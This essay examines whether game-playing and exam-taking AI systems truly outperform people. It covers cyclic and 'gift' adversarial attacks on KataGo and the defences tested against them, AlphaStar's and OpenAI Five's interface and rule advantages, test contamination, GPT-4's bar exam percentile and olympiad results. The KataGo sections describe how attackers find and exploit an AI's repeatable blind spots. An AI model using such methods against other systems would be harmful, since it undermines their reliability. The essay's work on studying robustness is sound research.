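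Nobody can test whether AlphaGo had the same weakness. It may well have had it, because people have used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, and the open-source programs among them learned in much the same way. If so, Lee Sedol could have beaten AlphaGo in 2016 with a method well within his ability, but he could not have learned it from AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui.

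### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu picked positions containing rings by hand from the attacking program's games, and in December 2022 he began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from them. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 6% of its games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo did search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, for about half as long as its original training, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the old network fell from 97% to 56%, so it had lost some of its original skill while learning the new one.

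Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which he had continued with more positions. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the latest version and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because the weakness might have come from KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They attacked each defended program with the same training method as before.

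| Program attacked | Attack | Attack's computing cost, as a share of the program's training cost | Attacker's win rate at the stated number of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 10% | 97% at 4,096; 72% at ten million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
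| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker from outside the series | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

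The original attack's share is 10% here because Tseng and colleagues estimated that training KataGo took more compute than Wang and colleagues had estimated. At about 64 visits, the December 2023 network passes the best human rating ever recorded, so a low visit count in the table does not mean a weak opponent.

Wu's method worked against every attack included in training and failed against the next one. The retrained attackers still used rings, but with a different size, place or filling. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the network had to learn each variation separately. Only the gift attack used a new idea. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones in a line of play that depends on taking one back. The rules forbid repeating an earlier position of the whole board, which blocks the recapture and brings one of the attacker's dead groups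 back to life. A comment in the discussion of *Beyond the board* describes it as a straightforward blind spot two or three moves deep, and the attack quickly becomes less effective above about 1,000 visits.

After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but still lost to the last one, which it had never trained against. A new attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions also learned to beat it, though only when KataGo searched little. This was some progress, because the original attack had quickly become effective against the undefended network at high search, while the new one stopped improving. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as teaching KataGo to resist them. The defended version was about 107 Elo points weaker at ordinary Go than the one it started from, a small loss for a program rated more than 1,000 points above any human.

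The vision transformer had the same weakness. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break a ring in a position that Black was winning, the transformer's estimate of White's chances fell from 80% to 2%, although the true result stayed the same. This test is the weakest of the three as evidence about superhuman play, because the attacker used more computing power than the program's training did, and the program reached the level of the best humans only with tens of thousands of visits per move.

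The team also arranged three games between this program and professionals, and the program won two. Ryan Li won the other with a notoriously difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. The researchers then asked Li to avoid that opening, and he lost the next game. One game with the opening and one without it are only suggestive, but they show how much such a request can affect a 2–1 score that people might quote as a measure of strength.

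Pelrine could also beat defended programs by hand, though with more difficulty than before. With one version of the cyclic attack, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network once at 512 visits. With the version that uses a larger ring, he succeeded on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo did not search, and it requires more precision as the search grows, according to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The vision transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. Counts of attempts until a success don't give a reliable win rate, but these results are far from 14 wins in 15. The retraining has probably made KataGo much harder for people to beat this way.

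Other researchers have looked for a better network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of KataGo's type of network and a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, it is stronger than an ordinary network of similar size and misjudges fewer rings, but it is still vulnerable. Searching for weaknesses may also become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that looks for situations a program handles badly without training an opponent. To exploit such a situation, an attacker would still have to bring it about against a program that is trying to win, which was the hard part of the cyclic attack.

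KataGo has kept improving, and its latest release is from August 2026. Researchers still use it to evaluate positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for instance, measures the tension in a position from KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their win rates are weak evidence of how today's networks would do. Results up to that date give some reason to expect that a new attack would work and would take real effort to find.

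### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs: strong human players beat the strongest AIs* argues that a program that regularly loses to a person isn't superhuman, if the word means better than the best people. This argument is hard to rebut for the networks of 2022. Pelrine won nearly every game, and he won even after giving KataGo nine handicap stones, which showed that he didn't need to be nearly as strong as KataGo overall to beat it. For the networks of 2024, there is much less evidence that people can win consistently, and trained programs, rather than people, achieved the high win rates.

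Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. Under this standard, an observer who knows everything may stop the game at any point and let a person of ordinary skill, who doesn't know what went wrong later in the game, choose the next moves. A program is not human-robust if there are points where this person would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program. None of the programs in the table meets this standard, because an amateur can defend against these attacks practically every time, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring.

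Human champions would sometimes fail this test too. In 2006 Kramnik overlooked a checkmate on the next move that almost any club player taking over at that moment would have seen. But KataGo's opponents can make it repeat its mistake in game after game, which Kramnik's opponent could not do to him. For a claim about prepared opponents, KataGo's weakness matters more because it is repeatable than because the blunder is large.

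KataGo remains far better than any person at ordinary Go, even though it can lose to an attacking program that novices beat. The 2022 network at 4,096 visits has an estimated rating of about 5,100, and the highest human rating on the same scale is 3,877. The estimate comes from a chain of games between programs, so the exact figure is uncertain, but no professional who plays normally has a realistic chance against KataGo.

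Defenders of the program can also say that the comparison was unequal, because nobody has ever searched a person for weaknesses with the effort that Wang and colleagues put into KataGo. That would require a copy of a professional who plays a million games without learning anything and answers questions about any position on request. Perhaps such a search would find some strange sequence that beats a champion every time. The defenders are right about the effort, so no one can claim to have shown that people lack such weaknesses.

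The attack on KataGo does not show that people have similar weaknesses, and such a weakness would probably not last in a person. Professionals' rivals study their games for years, and a simple method that let a weak player repeatedly beat a champion would be hard to keep secret. A person who had lost one large ring of stones would look out for the next, and a teacher can explain the danger to a beginner in a sentence. KataGo, by contrast, trained on such rings for well over a year and still lost to new variations.

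Part of KataGo's disadvantage comes from being frozen. Wang and colleagues note that people who meet a bot on a Go server can play it again and adjust, while the bot stays the same. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending a program by updating it while attackers are still learning, much as Libratus repaired its strategy overnight, but they did not test this. Their results therefore apply to programs that stay fixed while the other side searches for weaknesses, which is also how most people use KataGo.

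## Unfamiliar rules and interfaces: StarCraft II and Dota 2

In Go, a program and a professional see the same board and place one stone at a time, so the interface hardly affects the result. In a video game, a person plays through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, while a program can read the state of the game directly and send commands without physical movement. Developers have to decide how much of that difference to allow, and sometimes they also change the rules to make the game manageable for the program. Professionals may then be playing a game slightly different from the one they have practised.

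### What the games demand

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings and an army, and whoever destroys all the opponent's buildings wins. Both players act at the same time, so a player who spends five seconds on a battle is neglecting everything else. Each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units and has to scout the rest. The screen shows a small part of the map at a time, and players move this view, called the camera, to look or act elsewhere.

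In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and most of the map is again hidden. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program made roughly 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical chess game.

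### AlphaStar against two professionals

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played two professional StarCraft II players from the same team. It beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0, and a week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, when MaNa played AlphaStar once more, live, and won.

AlphaStar had learned to imitate human games and then played against other versions of itself in what DeepMind called a league. That training covered only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. TLO is a Zerg professional, so he had to play a race he doesn't use in competition. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes him as a Grandmaster-level Protoss player (Grandmaster is the game's top league), but his 5–0 loss is weak evidence of how he would have done with his own race. MaNa specialises in Protoss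 and was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, so he didn't have this disadvantage. An evenly matched program would win all five games only about 3% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain his loss.

The second asymmetry does apply to MaNa. AlphaStar was a group of agents with different strategies, and DeepMind drew a new one for every game from the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit within the league. A player who found a weakness in one agent therefore never faced that agent again. TLO had watched footage of AlphaStar beforehand and felt "extremely confident", according to COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros*, but he couldn't read an opponent whose strategy kept changing.

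Varying one's strategy is legitimate, and human players do it too. But a human player's habits carry over from one game to the next, while five separately trained agents need not share any habits. The mixture's 5–0 win over MaNa therefore doesn't show that any one of the agents, frozen, would have beaten him over a longer series.

MaNa's experience was also less useful in these matches. He told DeepMind he had realised how much his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. A columnist in The Escapist compared the matches to a child beating Serena Williams at tennis, except that Williams has to wear skis and the child is really five children.

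### Sight and speed

In these ten games AlphaStar had no camera. It received a list of all visible units on the map with their exact properties, as if it were playing with the view zoomed all the way out. The parts of the map that its units couldn't see stayed hidden.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar to a rate of 600 actions a minute over any five seconds and 300 over any full minute, basing these limits on human play. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, and MaNa averaged 390. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions, not because of its speed or interface.

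Average action rates are a poor guide here because players waste many actions. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined the second game against MaNa. MaNa's action rate peaked early, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's rate peaked in the battle that probably decided the game. The five-second limit allowed it 50 actions, and it could take most of them within a second or two.

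Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's fastest five-second stretches with those in 15 games between professionals. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside battle, where holding down a key can repeat a command many times. In battle they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450. One player won a game with a battle peak of 215. AlphaStar went above 400 in battle 14 times and above 500 six times, with no misplaced clicks. Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye which stretches counted as battle, but the gap is large enough that some errors would not erase it.

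AlphaStar did not have to move a camera, which made this speed more useful. In one game, MaNa's army was built around Immortals, which normally beat the Stalkers that AlphaStar had. AlphaStar attacked from three sides at once, over more ground than fits on one screen, and pulled back damaged Stalkers one by one. MaNa later attributed AlphaStar's victories to its mechanics.

DeepMind's main evidence on the other side was a new version that had to use a camera and nearly matched the original on DeepMind's internal ratings. But both versions could click with perfect accuracy, and the ratings came from games between programs, so they can't be used to measure how much this accuracy helped against a person. Speed and precision probably contributed a great deal to the December results, though the games aren't enough to determine how much.

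### The live loss

In the broadcast, MaNa played a prototype of the camera version that had trained for only seven days. GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* reports that it had about 20 years of play experience, compared with up to 200 for the earlier agents. MaNa kept flying a transport with a few strong units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and away again. AlphaStar moved its whole army back and forth in response, and MaNa used the time to build a better army.

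At least three things had changed since December: the view, the amount of training and MaNa's knowledge of how such agents play. Korzekwa thinks the first two mattered most. In DeepMind's league, agents with about a week's training lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa. But Korzekwa also finds it hard to dismiss the possibility that the December agents had the same flaw. MaNa had played each of them only once, and one live game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

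### The anonymous ladder test

DeepMind addressed several of these objections in its next test. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2019) describes a version that could play all three races against all three, with a separate neural network for each race it played. It used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The game's own counter may record up to three actions for each of these, according to DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar*. By that counter, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, and the human players averaged between 234 and 317.

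AlphaStar played on Blizzard's public ladder in Europe, which matches players of similar strength. Players could choose whether to take part, but they did not know which games were against AlphaStar because it used anonymous accounts. Its final ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, on average above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

That still leaves up to about 180 European players ahead of it. TLO's own rating was about 6,335, and under Blizzard's rating model, a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability

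P = Φ(d / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Against a player with TLO's rating, AlphaStar would win about 46% of games with Protoss and 19% with Zerg. Each rating rests on 30 games, which gives a standard error of at least 130 points, so the Protoss version may have been somewhat better or worse than TLO. Vinyals and colleagues claim Grandmaster level, which the data support, and do not claim that AlphaStar was better than the best players.

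| Test | Program's view | What the opponents knew | AlphaStar's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLO, December 2018 | All visible units at once | Footage of earlier play, but a new agent each game | Won 5–0 |
| MaNa, December 2018 | All visible units at once | A new agent each game | Won 5–0 |
| MaNa, January 2019 | Through a camera | Five games against earlier agents | Lost 0–1 |
| Public ladder, 2019 | Through a camera, with tighter limits on actions | Only that they might meet it | Rated 5,835 to 6,275 |

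Some differences in the interface remained. AlphaStar could select any set of its units anywhere on the map and could target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can. It also received facts that people have to remember or work out, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit. But it reacted slowly to surprises, because it decided in advance when to look at the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, and then needed another 110 milliseconds to respond. TLO approved these conditions and said the program's control didn't feel superhuman. He had advised the team and is an author of the *Nature* article, so he isn't neutral, but the detailed figures support his view.

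Besides keeping the conditions normal, the secrecy removed the risk that people would play differently because they knew their opponent was a strong program. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) reports that some expert StarCraft II players, once told that their opponent was superhuman, decided it was unbeatable and settled for lesser goals such as lasting longer. This evidence is weak, because only 32 people took part and much of the study relied on simulated players.

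Anonymity also stops people from preparing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation by someone who played it repeatedly. When players saw through the anonymity midway, DeepMind stopped that stage of the test and later spread the games over several accounts. Players still posted dozens of replays of games they believed were against AlphaStar. In these replays, Korzekwa saw the program block itself in with its own buildings, crowd its units into a dangerous bottleneck and stick to a plan that wasn't working. MaNa also said he could still spot weaknesses. A player who could have arranged a long series against one of these accounts might well have done better than the ratings predict.

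To find weaknesses during training, DeepMind had included exploiter agents in the league. Some of these played only against the current main agents and tried to beat them, much as the program of Wang and colleagues later did to KataGo. The main agents then had to learn to counter them. The main agents also played more often against past opponents they had trouble beating. The chance of selecting an opponent was proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and a larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. With p = 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time is selected 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

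After 44 days the league held almost 900 saved agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles of three agents that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents. The main agents could therefore be ranked fairly cleanly against one another. Specialists built to beat a particular opponent upset the ranking, but human professionals never had the chance to specialize in this way.

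### OpenAI Five and the changed game

OpenAI Five was five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero in Dota 2. At each step it received about 16,000 values describing the game, including the health and position of every unit its team could see. A person has to click on units one at a time to get some of this information. Berner and colleagues tried to give the program only information a person could find out, and believed that the remaining differences did not bias the comparison much.

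*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites a Motherboard article that compared OpenAI Five to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". It also reports the researcher Mike Cook's objection that the five heroes combined their abilities with a precision that seemed impossible for people. The program's average reaction time of 217 milliseconds is close to the 250 or so that people typically need to respond to something they see. But the program's delay stayed the same whatever was happening, whereas a person watching several heroes at once will usually take longer.

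OpenAI also changed the game. In the early matches, each player had a courier (a creature that carries purchases from the base to the hero) that opponents couldn't kill, while in the ordinary game of the time a team shared one courier that could be killed. That probably made constant fighting safer, because supplies always arrived. Teams also couldn't fight Roshan, a powerful monster whose reward often decides games. In the final version, players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control extra units.

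The smaller pool matters because professionals spend much of their preparation on which heroes work well together and against others. If no hero appears twice, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million different pairings of two teams, while 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. The program had played a huge number of practice games with the smaller pool. Professionals knew the heroes, but much of what they knew about choosing between them no longer applied.

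In 2018 OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat a team of semi-professionals and former professionals, and players complained about the rules. OpenAI then removed most of the restrictions but kept the hero limit, and the program lost to professionals at The International, the game's main annual tournament. The opponents were stronger and the rules closer to normal, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

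Changing the rules can also hurt the program. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five for ten months while the game and their own code kept changing, and moved it to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before its biggest match. They adapted the existing network each time instead of starting again. They later trained a second program from scratch on the final rules, using about a fifth as much computing power, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The second program also benefited from settings the team had already worked out, but Berner and colleagues think repeated adaptation left OpenAI Five weaker than it could have been.

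On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. The 95% lower bound on its true win rate, calculated as for the earlier matches, is about 22%. The result shows that the program could compete with the champions under these rules, but OG had almost no time in two games to learn how it played.

### Four days of public play

Berner and colleagues recognised this limit. To find out whether people could beat OpenAI Five consistently with creative or unusual play, they opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

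OpenAI's 99.4% figure counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, some of them right after the choice of heroes. People were probably losing most of these games when they quit. Without these games, the program won 99.0% of the remaining 4,117. A more important limitation is that the average team played just over two games, which is too few to find a weakness and use it. The 99.4% is therefore a precise estimate of how the program did against a mixed group of unprepared opponents.

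Canaan and colleagues note that one team won ten games in a row. If every team had the average chance of winning, about 0.6% a game, the probability of ten straight wins would be around 4 in 10^23. So this team either was far better than the rest or had found a method it could repeat. Strength alone is a doubtful explanation because the world champions, OG, had just lost both their games, although two games are weak evidence of what OG could have done in ten. The other 28 winning teams shared at most 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

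The overall win rate predicts how OpenAI Five would do against a random team from the public, while the streak shows that at least one team could beat it repeatedly under the same rules. The trial ended after four days, so the win rate doesn't show how many other teams could have done the same with more time. Visitors had likewise found reliable ways to beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot in 2017. The claim that OpenAI Five was superhuman is reasonable for unprepared opponents choosing from 17 heroes, but the public trial is evidence against it for prepared opponents.

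### Are the advantages the point?

Some people think that objections to how fast these systems act and how much they see miss the purpose of building them. Canaan and colleagues, who list seven dimensions along which a contest can be unfair, cite Haomiao Huang's argument that AlphaStar's research was meant to help with real problems, so it is good if the program finds a strategy that makes full use of its strengths. They agree that acting quickly and taking in more information than a person can may be very desirable outside games. For example, there would be no reason to slow down a program that controls a power grid to match a human operator.

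Korzekwa replies that everyone already knows computers are faster than people. A match is interesting as a measure of progress in AI if it shows that a program makes better decisions, which winning by clicking faster doesn't show. There is also a practical reason for limits. Vinyals and colleagues found that raising AlphaStar's action limit made it weaker, possibly because the agent spent its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

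Each position is right about a different claim. A company that wants to know whether a system can do a job should test it with all its speed and sensors. If the claim is that the system understands the game better than a professional, its limits have to be close to human ones. Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that a completely fair comparison would require a machine that is essentially a human being. That is true but not very useful, since developers can remove particular advantages and measure how much each one contributed. Neither position justifies denying people time to study the program, because a system that is fast but easy to trick will also fail outside a game once somebody has a reason to look for the trick.

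### Games that the program has not seen

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had practised their games far longer than any person could. People may have the advantage in a new game. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University and one of Canaan's co-authors, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen before.

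Their explanation is that designers build games around human intuition and common sense. Canaan and colleagues had similarly argued in 2019 that a person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid. People therefore bring years of relevant experience to an unfamiliar game, and counting only the hours they spend on that game leaves this experience out.

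Togelius and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a program that learned by trial and error, with a reward for exploring, might need 4 million keyboard actions to finish a game. That is about 37 hours of continuous play, while people usually work out a new game in under ten hours. The gap in actions is wider than the gap in hours because the program acts about 30 times a second. A person playing for ten hours at five actions a second, a professional's pace, would take 180,000 actions, or about a twentieth as many.

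They proposed a test that would equalise the time, in which a system would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in roughly the time a person needs. They said nobody was close to solving this challenge or even seriously attempting it.

Language models have improved quickly, so a conclusion based on the models available at the time may soon be out of date. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025, already weakens the general claim. It combines an earlier game-playing agent with the company's Gemini language model, and DeepMind says it can play 3D games it wasn't trained on. But playing a new game is easier than winning it in the time a person would take, which the proposed test requires a system to do 100 times.

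## Exams and competitions: questions seen before, time, tools and attempts

In an exam, a person and an AI system answer the same fixed questions and have no opponent to study, so the main information asymmetry arises when one side has already seen the questions or very similar ones. One side may also have more time, better tools or extra attempts.

Students prepare with past papers, which is partly why examiners write new questions every year. A language model may have read the past papers too, along with the official answers and years of online discussion. If researchers test it on one of those papers, it may recall an answer that a student would have to work out.

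### Testing for contamination

*Test of Time* (2025) notes that a model can score higher through memory instead of reasoning when the test questions are in its training data, a problem called contamination. An outsider could check for this by searching the training data for the questions, but most leading developers don't publish that data.

Even partial contamination can change a score a lot. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and solves a share a of the rest by itself. Its expected score is

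s = c + (1 − c)a

If a model remembers 40% of an exam's answers and can solve half of the other questions, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, or 70%. A model that solves 70% of the questions by reasoning gets the same score. On an equally difficult exam it hadn't seen, the first model would drop to 50%.

Researchers can look for such a drop by comparing questions published before and after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. Mathematics contests suit this test because they set new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions, and finds signs that most leading models had seen the 2024 AIME, a contest for American high school students. On newly released contests, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still outperformed the top 1% of human participants. Contamination had therefore inflated some older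 scores, but by 2025 the best models could score very highly without it.

A single contest is a small sample for this purpose. If a model answers 13 of 15 questions correctly on an old paper and 10 of 15 on a new one, the gap is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is about 15 points. *MathArena* gave each model four attempts per problem, which averages out some of the chance variation in the model's answers but not in the examiners' choice of problems. The new paper may also be harder. Students' scores on each paper help to check this, because a harder paper lowers their scores too.

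Researchers can also write a new version of an old test, with different questions in the same style and at the same level. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. Some families of models did worse on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. Researchers can write as many new questions as they like, so this method can detect smaller gaps than a contest can. With 1,000 questions in each version, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 84% is four standard errors.

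*Test of Time* cites several studies in which researchers rewrote existing questions, sometimes with the help of another language model, and reports that the tested models consistently did worse on the rewritten versions. The models may have memorised the original questions, but the rewritten ones may also be clumsier or harder, or the models may be sensitive to wording without having memorised anything. The evidence for memorisation is stronger if people also answer both versions and find them equally difficult.

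Many of the scores that companies published before 2025 came from tests that were old enough to have leaked and easy by present standards. In July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI estimated that the best people take about 0.1 minutes to solve a problem from GSM8K, 1 minute for one from the harder MATH set, 10 minutes for one from the AIME and 100 minutes for one from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The early scores are now mainly useful as history, and some show how easily a comparison with people can mislead even if the model has never seen the questions.

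### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* gives the model's score as 297. A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so 297 points can correspond to very different percentiles depending on the group.

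*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking to an approximate conversion table for the February exam in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score well below the average candidate, so the same score earns a higher percentile. Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of candidates.

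| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | Near the 90th | |
| July test-takers | Below the 69th | About the 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| People who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose GPT-4 beats 62% of first-time candidates and 97% of those retaking the exam, and 80% of the group are retaking it. GPT-4 then beats 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90% of the whole group. (The 97% and 80% are invented.) Similar arithmetic connects the last two rows of the table. GPT-4 passed, so everyone who failed scored below it, and leaving them out lowers its percentile. If 27% of first-time candidates fail, a model at the 62nd percentile among all of them is at about the 48th among those who pass.

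The last two rows depend on assumptions about how scores are distributed, so the figures could be off by several points. VnExpress reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. But the direction of the change is hard to dispute, because it follows from who takes the exam in February.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, Martínez argues for comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the claim is about how it compares with a lawyer. The essay result matters most for the second claim, since writing is a central part of a lawyer's job and GPT-4's essays were worse than those of about 85% of people who passed. All these groups had a strong reason to do their best, which participants in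 a paid study may not have.

Martínez also noted that the model before GPT-4 had scored around the 10th percentile. GPT-4's rise of 80 percentile points was twice its rise on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The difference could come partly from the exams themselves, but it is also what one would expect if the February group made GPT-4's score look too good.

### The mathematical olympiad, 2024 to 2026

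A new contest removes most of the doubt about whether a model has seen the questions before, and AI companies have used the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for this purpose since 2024. Each country sends up to six high school students, who write full proofs with pen and paper in two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days. Each session has three problems worth seven points each, for a maximum total of 42 over the two days.

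The first medal-level result came from two Google DeepMind programs in 2024. AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one, for 28 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems into a formal language, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The programs solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Students have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so three days is 48 times as long.

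AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that for the hardest problems, the system generated millions of related problems, tried to prove or disprove them, and trained on its successes. Students also try easier versions of a problem, but only a handful. With this method, AlphaProof proved the hardest problem of the year, which only five of the 609 students solved.

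Two mathematicians with IMO gold medals, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the answers under the official rules. The comparison was weaker in other respects. Terence Tao, a mathematician who won IMO gold as a child, praised the work but pointed to the large amount of computing per problem and the human help with translation. Scientific American reported that Gowers expected the solving times to fall as the programs became more efficient, and they did so within a year.

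In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced an IMO score of 35, the gold-medal threshold, after solving the first five problems but not the sixth. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's model read the official problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. It explored several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind also gave it access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. IMO coordinators, who also mark the students' work, graded its answers.

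OpenAI organised its own test, in which an experimental model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without internet access or other tools, and three former IMO medallists graded its proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Only 26 of the 630 students, about 4%, scored higher than the model's 35. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) puts that score at the 92nd percentile, and the two figures probably differ because many students also scored exactly 35.

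In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each reported a perfect score of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that seven of the 666 students did so. The organisers gave the companies the problems only after the students had finished, and set a deadline for answers. Xiaohongshu says the rules barred any human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the work. Outside the official process, the investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other leading systems and reported that each scored 42 points.

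By then, winning gold no longer required much money. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), the software company Cline reports the results of running several models on the 2026 problems. Its graders didn't know which model had written each proof, and the company checked the records to make sure no model had browsed the web. Cline warns that changes to the prompt or the number of retries can shift a score on so few problems. The gold threshold was 29 points, down from 35 in 2025, so a score of 30 would have won gold in 2026 and silver the year before.

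### A contest with the rules set in advance

For the IMO results, each company set most of its own conditions. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, where students write programs to solve machine-learning problems, set up a separate contest for AI models in August 2026 and published the rules beforehand. Each model has two six-hour windows with three problems in each (IOAI, 2026). The organisers release the problems to the companies when the matching student round starts, so nobody can study them early.

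Each company runs its own model and submits the resulting programs to the website Kaggle, which runs them all in the same environment and scores them. An entrant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each program should run in less than half an hour, but 50 half-hour runs would take 25 hours one after another, so a model could use all 50 submissions on slow programs only if many of them ran at once. The rules fix the computing power for running the programs, but the companies supply the computing power that the models use to write them.

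| Entry | Time | Form of the problems | Attempts | Graded by | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, IMO 2024 (28 of 42) | Minutes to three days per problem | People translated them into a formal language | Search through many possible proofs, with training on millions of variants | Gowers and Myers | The company |
| Google DeepMind, IMO 2025 (35 of 42) | 4.5 hours per session | Ordinary language | Parallel lines of reasoning, number undisclosed | IMO coordinators | The company, on 21 July, with the IMO's permission |
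| OpenAI, IMO 2025 (35 of 42) | 4.5 hours per session | Ordinary language | Undisclosed | Three former medallists | The company, on 19 July |
| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, IMO 2026 (42 of 42 each) | A deadline set by the organisers | Not reported | Not reported | IMO organisers | The companies |
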